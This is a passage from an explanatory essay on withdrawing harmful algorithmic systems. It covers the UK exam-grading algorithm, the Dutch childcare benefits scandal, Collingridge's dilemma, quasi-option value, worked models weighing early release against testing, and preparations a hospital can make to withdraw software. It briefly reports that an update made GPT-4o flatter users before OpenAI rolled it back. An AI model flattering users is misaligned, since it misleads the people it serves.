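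Four days after the results came out, the government replaced the algorithm's grades with teachers' grades, though students could keep the algorithm's grade if it was higher. *Teaching Resources for Embedding Ethics in Mathematics* (2023) notes that the prime minister later blamed a "mutant algorithm".

Even with the right grades, some students had to wait a year or go elsewhere because some universities had filled their courses in those four days. The correction also inflated grades, because teachers had been more generous than examiners usually are. The share of A-level entries in England with an A or A* rose from about a quarter in 2019 to almost two fifths, and grades did not return to roughly their earlier level until 2023.

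Upol Ehsan and his co-authors call effects that outlast a system its "algorithmic imprint". Their 2022 study of the same grades drew on 47 interviews in Bangladesh, where many students take British A-levels. They found that removing the algorithm did not undo its effects on schools, relationships or individual students. Johnson and colleagues summarise the imprint as a system's continuing influence on infrastructure, organisations and social norms after its use has ended.

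The withdrawn algorithm also affected the grades that replaced its results. Teachers had produced their estimates as input to an algorithm that was supposed to correct any generosity. When the government dropped the algorithm, those estimates became the final results. Teachers might have graded differently if they had known this in advance, and so might schools if they had had time to compare their standards with others. Cancelling the adjustment therefore did not give students the grades they would have received if nobody had planned to use an algorithm.

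### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Parents in the Netherlands can receive a state advance towards the cost of childcare. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to choose which applications to check for fraud, and the model's inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials stopped payments to parents they suspected. They could demand back everything a family had received, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature or a small unpaid fee.

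The model did not select all of these parents, and strict laws and harsh officials caused much of the harm. Switching the model off therefore could not have ended every false accusation, and it did not cancel any debts. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry condemned the treatment of the parents. The government promised each victim €30,000 that month and resigned in January 2021.

Johnson and colleagues describe this as a payment to all the families who were falsely accused, but the state first had to identify them. An early official estimate was about 26,000 parents. Almost 70,000 applied before the deadline at the end of 2023, and by 2025 officials had accepted more than half of them as victims. The state also cleared many of the victims' debts and set up smaller payments for their children.

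Claims for losses above €30,000 have taken the longest. Officials have to judge, often more than ten years later, whether a parent would have kept a job, a house or a business if they had not been falsely accused. As of 2025, the government aimed to finish by the end of 2027. On that schedule, compensation will have taken about as long as the tax authority used the model.

Child protection services removed more than 1,000 children from affected families. Many of those removals may have had other causes, and it is hard to establish which ones the scandal contributed to. Where it did contribute, compensation can't give parents and children back the years they spent apart.

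### What makes repair possible

The exam boards needed only days, while the Dutch state has needed years, in large part because the boards already had a complete list of the people affected and a replacement result for each. The Dutch state had to ask victims to come forward, then reconstruct what had happened to them. With open weights, nobody has a list of who holds copies, and the developer cannot retrieve the files from people who want to keep them, whatever it pays.

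Repairing past decisions requires good records, but cleaning up data often means destroying those records. If a shop deletes every image from a face recognition system, the system can't flag those people again, but the shop may also lose its only way to find the customers it wrongly accused. The order against Everalbum allowed the company to keep material it needed as evidence in a lawsuit, which helps only if somebody has already sued. A regulator could instead require a company to identify and notify the people it harmed before deleting their records, and to store the records securely until those people have had time to respond.

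## What reversibility is worth

Withdrawing a system cannot repair everything, so owners need to think about withdrawal before release. They can release the system and rely on being able to take it back, or wait and test it further. Philosophers and economists have studied this choice since the 1970s, at first for land development, nuclear power and cars.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) repeats his example of the car. In 1908 it was easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution they would cause. Now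 everyone can see the pollution, but whole cities depend on cars.

A new technology gets harder to control partly because other technologies adapt to it, so changing it means changing them too. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list further obstacles Collingridge identified. Competitors concentrate on improving the dominant design and stop exploring alternatives. Experts and companies with a stake in a technology deflect criticism of it. Large projects with long lead times and specialised infrastructure are slow and expensive to correct.

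The dilemma fits the algorithms that cut home care in Arkansas and Idaho, where officials had organised their work around the software by the time the harm was clear. It fits chatbots less well. GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for almost a year when OpenAI undid an update that made it flatter users, and the rollback took about a day. An old and popular system can still be easy to withdraw if its owner controls every copy and has kept the previous version.

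Collingridge thought that predicting a new technology's effects was hopeless and advised people to make decisions they could easily correct. By this he meant decisions whose mistakes are quick and cheap to detect, do little damage and cost little to fix. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money. A developer cannot spend its whole budget on detecting and correcting errors, some of which will be trivial, and it cannot tell how much to spend without some idea of how likely and how serious the errors are. Croy argues that prediction is a matter of degree, and that even a rough estimate of the danger helps a developer decide how much to spend on flexibility.

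### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis makes irreversible projects look better than they are. The correction became known as quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information someone gains by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the decision is irreversible and there is a chance to learn more.

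Fisher and Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) sets out a two-period version. Suppose a government is deciding whether to build on a valley that it could not restore afterwards. In the second period, the buildings have an 80% chance of yielding a benefit of 10 and a 20% chance of causing a loss of 30, so on average they are worth 2. If the government leaves the valley alone at first and learns nothing, it can expect 2 from building later. If it waits and learns which outcome to expect, it will build only in the good case, so it can expect 80% of 10, or 8. The quasi-option value is the difference, 6, which equals the 20% chance of the loss multiplied by the 30 avoided.

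A government that looks only at the average will build at once if the first period brings any benefit, while one that allows for learning will do so only if that benefit is more than 6. Arrow and Fisher argued that irreversible projects must meet a stricter test, not that they are always wrong.

All this assumes that the information arrives whether or not anyone builds. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning, and contrast it with dependent learning, where people find out only by going ahead. An oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed. But biologists can study a valley's plants without clearing them, and Fisher and Hanemann thought that learning was independent in most environmental questions. Much of the disagreement about releasing AI early is about which kind of learning applies.

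### A two-period example with a rollback

An owner can sometimes withdraw an AI system, whereas the valley cannot be restored. Suppose a system is harmful with probability *q*. If it is sound, it yields a benefit *B* in each of two periods. If it is harmful, it does harm *H* in each period it runs and leaves lasting harm *K*. The fault becomes clear by the end of the first period, and the owner then tries to withdraw the system. The rollback holds with probability *r*, meaning that use stops for good and does not shift to an equally harmful substitute.

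A harmful system therefore costs *H* in the first period and, on average, (1 − *r*)*H* in the second. Nothing removes the residue. The expected value of deploying now is

2(1 − *q*)*B* − *q*[(2 − *r*)*H* + *K*].

The owner could instead spend the first period on a test that reveals every fault, then release the system only if it is sound. This option is worth (1 − *q*)*B*.

If *q* = 0.2, *B* = 10, *H* = 30 and *K* = 5, deploying now is worth 16 − 0.2 × (65 − 30*r*), or 3 + 6*r*, and waiting is worth 8. Deploying now is better only if *r* is more than 5/6, about 0.83.

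The 6 in this result is the quasi-option value from the valley. A rollback that always held would be worth 6 because it would give the owner the same free choice in the second period as waiting does. Waiting also avoids the residue and the first period's harm, but gives up that period's benefit.

Few real tests find every fault. If this one finds only half of the harmful systems, an owner who waits has a 10% chance of passing a harmful system and releasing it in the second period, with a loss of 30 plus the residue of 5. Waiting is then worth 8 − 0.1 × 35, or 4.5, and deploying at once is better if *r* is above 0.25.

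| Chance that a rollback holds | Deploying now | Waiting for a perfect test | Waiting for a test that finds half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 8 | 4.5 |
| 0.25 | 4.5 | 8 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 8 | 4.5 |
| 0.83 | 8 | 8 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 9 | 8 | 4.5 |

These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured *r*. The example shows only how test quality and reversibility together affect the decision. An owner whose rollbacks hold half the time should wait if its tests are excellent and deploy if they are poor. Arguments about early release often consider only how much a laboratory test can find, or only how easily a developer can reverse a mistake.

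If the residue *K* were 10 instead of 5, deploying now would be worth 2 + 6*r*, which would equal the value of waiting for the perfect test only if the rollback were certain to hold. If *K* were larger than 10, waiting would always be better.

The model assumes that somebody always notices the fault in time, which biases it towards early deployment. If the chance of that is only 50%, a rollback that would hold nine times in ten prevents the second period's harm in only 45% of cases. The owner should then compare 0.45, not 0.9, with the threshold. This adjustment is significant, since Australia's Robodebt scheme ran for nearly four years.

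The value of *r* also varies between AI systems. It is close to zero for a model with open weights and much higher for a chatbot on its developer's servers. It can also differ between faults in the same product. For example, Waymo can keep its cars off a freeway more reliably than it can make them recognise a closed lane.

### The case for releasing gradually

Developers usually argue that some faults appear only in use. Sam Altman said in a 2025 interview that AI's long-term risks were real but hard to imagine precisely, and that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn" (quoted in Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He believes that learning about AI is what Fisher and Hanemann call dependent, meaning that it requires deployment.

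Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, worked out what follows if he is right. Suppose AI yields a benefit of 10 per period but, if it turns out to be harmful, also does damage of 40, for a net loss of 30. A government that could learn nothing would adopt it only if the chance of harm were below 25%. If adopting AI fully in the first period would reveal any harm, and the government could then stop, a government that cares equally about both periods should accept a chance of harm of up to 40%, since 10 − 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 10 = 0. It accepts an expected loss in the first period in return for finding out whether it can safely continue. (The 2024 draft prints a formula that gives a higher limit, apparently because of a sign error.)

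This result holds only if adoption can be reversed without leaving any residue. When Gans assumed that adoption was irreversible, he found a middle range of risk in which it was best to adopt AI only partially at first. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he similarly recommends small experiments over a pause, while it is still possible to limit the damage.

Delay also has a downside that its supporters can overlook. In the worked example, an owner that waits gives up 8 in expected benefits from a system that is probably sound. If the system is a medical tool or a safer car, people could die whom an earlier release would have saved. The people who would have benefited are usually impossible to identify, so they can't campaign for an earlier release the way victims of a faulty system can for its withdrawal.

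The argument's weak point is the claim that only release can reveal the fault. OpenAI recognised GPT-4o's flattery after release, but a suitable test could have revealed it beforehand. Other effects are harder to find in advance. No laboratory test would have shown how attached people would become to GPT-4o over a year of daily conversation.

### How small a release can be

Even when learning depends on deployment, a small deployment may be enough. Fisher and Hanemann point out that the right policy depends on how much development is needed to get the information. If a small deployment is enough, there is no reason to start with a larger one.

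Suppose the owner in the worked example releases its system to a tenth of its users in the first period, and this reveals any fault. The benefits, harm and residue in that period are all a tenth as large, and a sound system still reaches everyone in the second. The pilot is worth 7.5 + 0.6*r*. If rollbacks hold half the time, that is 7.8, which is almost as good as the perfect test and better than a full release (6) or waiting for the poor test (4.5).

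But a small pilot can miss faults. If it found only half of them, its value would fall to 4.5, and a full release would be the better choice again. Pilots are most likely to miss rare faults. A fault that appears in one conversation in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a pilot of 1,000 conversations. Guerreiro and colleagues allow for this by assuming that the chance of learning something rises with the number of testers until it reaches certainty. They also assume that the harm people see in the short run is only a rough guide to long-run harm.

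Guerreiro and colleagues propose a regulator that first decides whether to allow a release or require a trial with limited users. After a trial, it decides whether the developer may release the system widely or must withdraw it. They compare this with the "sandboxes" in which financial regulators let firms try products on a limited number of customers. Britain's financial regulator introduced these in 2015, and more than 50 others have followed. Guerreiro and colleagues also cite a developer that limited a release voluntarily. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a restricted group access to its Claude Mythos model to learn about the model's risks.

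Some harms take time to emerge, however many people use a system. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model learning from use and learning over time together. They recommend a cap on how much a developer can expand in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. They prove that in their model no other policy offers a better guaranteed result when the regulator does not know what the developer has learned or how much harm to others the developer is ignoring. Under certain conditions, it is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never later have reason to abandon.

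Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that a developer can never scale back a technology once it has expanded. That assumption is too pessimistic for a hosted chatbot, but about right for open weights. Going slowly is valuable in their model because it preserves the choice to stop before the next expansion, even if nobody can undo the last one.

### The case against relying on withdrawal

A rollback becomes less likely to hold as people come to depend on a system. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of why they may depend on it too much. People who let AI do their thinking can lose some of their ability to handle unfamiliar problems. They partly consider how this loss affects them, but not how it affects everyone else, so they use AI more than is best for society. In the model, some use benefits both the individual and society,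 but skills collapse past a certain point. No data support this threshold, but the general worry is still reasonable for an office whose staff have not assessed a claim by hand for five years. An owner could therefore release a system when *r* is 0.9 and need to withdraw it when *r* is 0.4.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies Collingridge's dilemma to AI and warns that in high-stakes fields people may recognise the consequences only after serious damage. It also says that the dilemma results from human decisions and that regulation can change it.

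The developer that makes the decision also bears only part of the harm if it goes wrong. Suppose the developer in the worked example bears half of the harm and half of the residue but receives all of the benefits. Deploying is then worth 9.5 + 3*r* to the developer and waiting for the perfect test is worth 8, so it will deploy even if a rollback has no chance of holding. A developer that bears all of the harm and residue but optimistically puts the chance of harm at 10% instead of 20% will also deploy whatever *r* is. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society. The regulator cannot see how optimistic each developer is, so they prefer a regulator's decision to a tax on expected harm.

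Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, also find that companies adopt too much too soon when they do not pay for all the damage. They recommend adopting slowly at first, then speeding up as society learns about the risks. Gans replies that they favour waiting because they assume learning comes with time alone.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that competition may lead developers to release systems despite risks they have found. Competition also makes a withdrawal less effective when a rival offers the same harmful function, as with police facial recognition. It reduces the value of waiting too, because the harm may happen anyway. One company can fairly say that its own delay would achieve little, but that argument supports a limit on every developer much better than it supports having no limit.

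### Who agreed to the experiment

The people harmed by a system often never chose to use it, and the model above does not account for this. It offsets one group's losses against another group's gains, so a benefits algorithm could score well while taking money from the same poor families every year.

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, Van de Poel (2015) argues that any technology with little operating experience is an experiment on society, whatever its makers call it, and asks when such an experiment would be acceptable. An expert group advising the European Commission had similarly objected in 2007 that citizens were routinely becoming subjects "in experiments which are not called by name".

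Medical researchers ask each participant for informed consent. Van de Poel thinks this cannot work for most technologies. It is often impossible to identify everyone a technology may affect, and requiring consent from all of them would give each person a veto. Nobody can fully inform them either, because the risks are still unknown. He instead derives sixteen conditions from four principles of medical ethics.

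| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoid harm | Use other reasonable ways of learning about the risks first; monitor the results and protect privacy; be able and willing to change or stop the experiment; contain the risks; expand deliberately; stay flexible and avoid lock-in; do not weaken society's resilience |
| Do good | Have reason to expect social benefits; make clear who is responsible for what |
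| Respect autonomy | Inform the people affected; get approval from democratically legitimate bodies; let the people affected influence the experiment; let them withdraw from it |
| Be just | Protect vulnerable people or make sure they benefit; share dangers and benefits fairly; reverse any harm or, if that is impossible, compensate for it |

Van de Poel replaces individual consent with approval by an elected body. Since a majority could vote to impose the risks on a minority, the remaining conditions protect people who lose the vote. San Diego's council reviews police technology every year, which comes close to this kind of approval, although drivers still cannot opt out of licence plate readers.

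Developers' promises to correct course cover only a few of these conditions, mainly monitoring and stopping. They do not include giving the people affected a say or compensating them. A ChatGPT user who disliked an update could at least close the app, whereas people in Arkansas could not opt out of the home care algorithm.

Van de Poel treated each condition as a duty that a stronger moral reason can override, and he expected people to revise the list as they gained experience. A government might reasonably skip a lengthy approval process for a tool that could save lives in an epidemic. But this flexibility lets an impatient developer claim that its reasons are strong enough, so someone else should judge whether they are.

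### Preparing to withdraw

An owner can do much before release to make a rollback more likely to last. Suppose a hospital buys software that ranks X-rays by urgency so that radiologists see the most serious cases first. If the software starts putting serious cases at the bottom, the hospital will need another way to order the queue that same day.

The hospital could go back to reading scans in order of arrival, with referring doctors marking the urgent ones. It should test this fallback for a day every month or two, to find out how many extra radiologists it needs and to keep the doctors in the habit of marking urgent cases. A second supplier is another possible fallback. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, favours modular designs because they let a company benefit from later improvements without rebuilding everything around them. Modular design would also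 make it easier to replace a faulty model, if engineers had already tested the alternative.

The hospital's own staff should also be able to disconnect the software and confirm from their own records that it has stopped ranking scans. Otherwise they could end up like Evanston, which had to put bags over its cameras while it waited for the supplier. If the software runs on the supplier's servers, the hospital can still control the connection that sends the scans there.

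The contract should let the hospital suspend the software immediately for safety reasons without paying for the months it is off. It should also say what happens to the patients' data, including any model the supplier has trained on them. The hospital has the most bargaining power over these terms before it signs, when it can still choose another supplier. The hospital should keep a record of every ranking, so that doctors can find the patients whose scans the software wrongly put last.

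Starting in one department would limit the harm and the work of switching back. Staff elsewhere would still be using the old method, so they could help if the software failed. To keep this advantage, the hospital should expand only after checking results from the first department, not because the supplier offers a discount.

The last preparation is to decide in advance what will trigger a stop. Each week a radiologist could recheck 200 scans that the software ranked as least urgent. If more than two needed immediate attention, the head of radiology would have to switch the software off that day. The right number is a medical judgement, but the hospital should choose it before anyone has a reason to defend the software. Van de Poel requires an owner to be willing as well as able to stop, and a written trigger helps make the owner willing. The hospital should also state what evidence would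 justify turning the software back on.

These preparations cost money, so Croy's question of how much to spend applies here too. In the worked example, suppose they raise *r* from 0.5 to 0.9. If the test finds only half of the harmful systems, the owner would deploy even without the preparations. They raise the value of deploying from 6 to 8.4, so they are worth up to 2.4. If the test is perfect, the owner would wait without the preparations, for an expected value of 8, so they are worth only up to 0.4. An owner should therefore spend most on them when it cannot find out enough before release.
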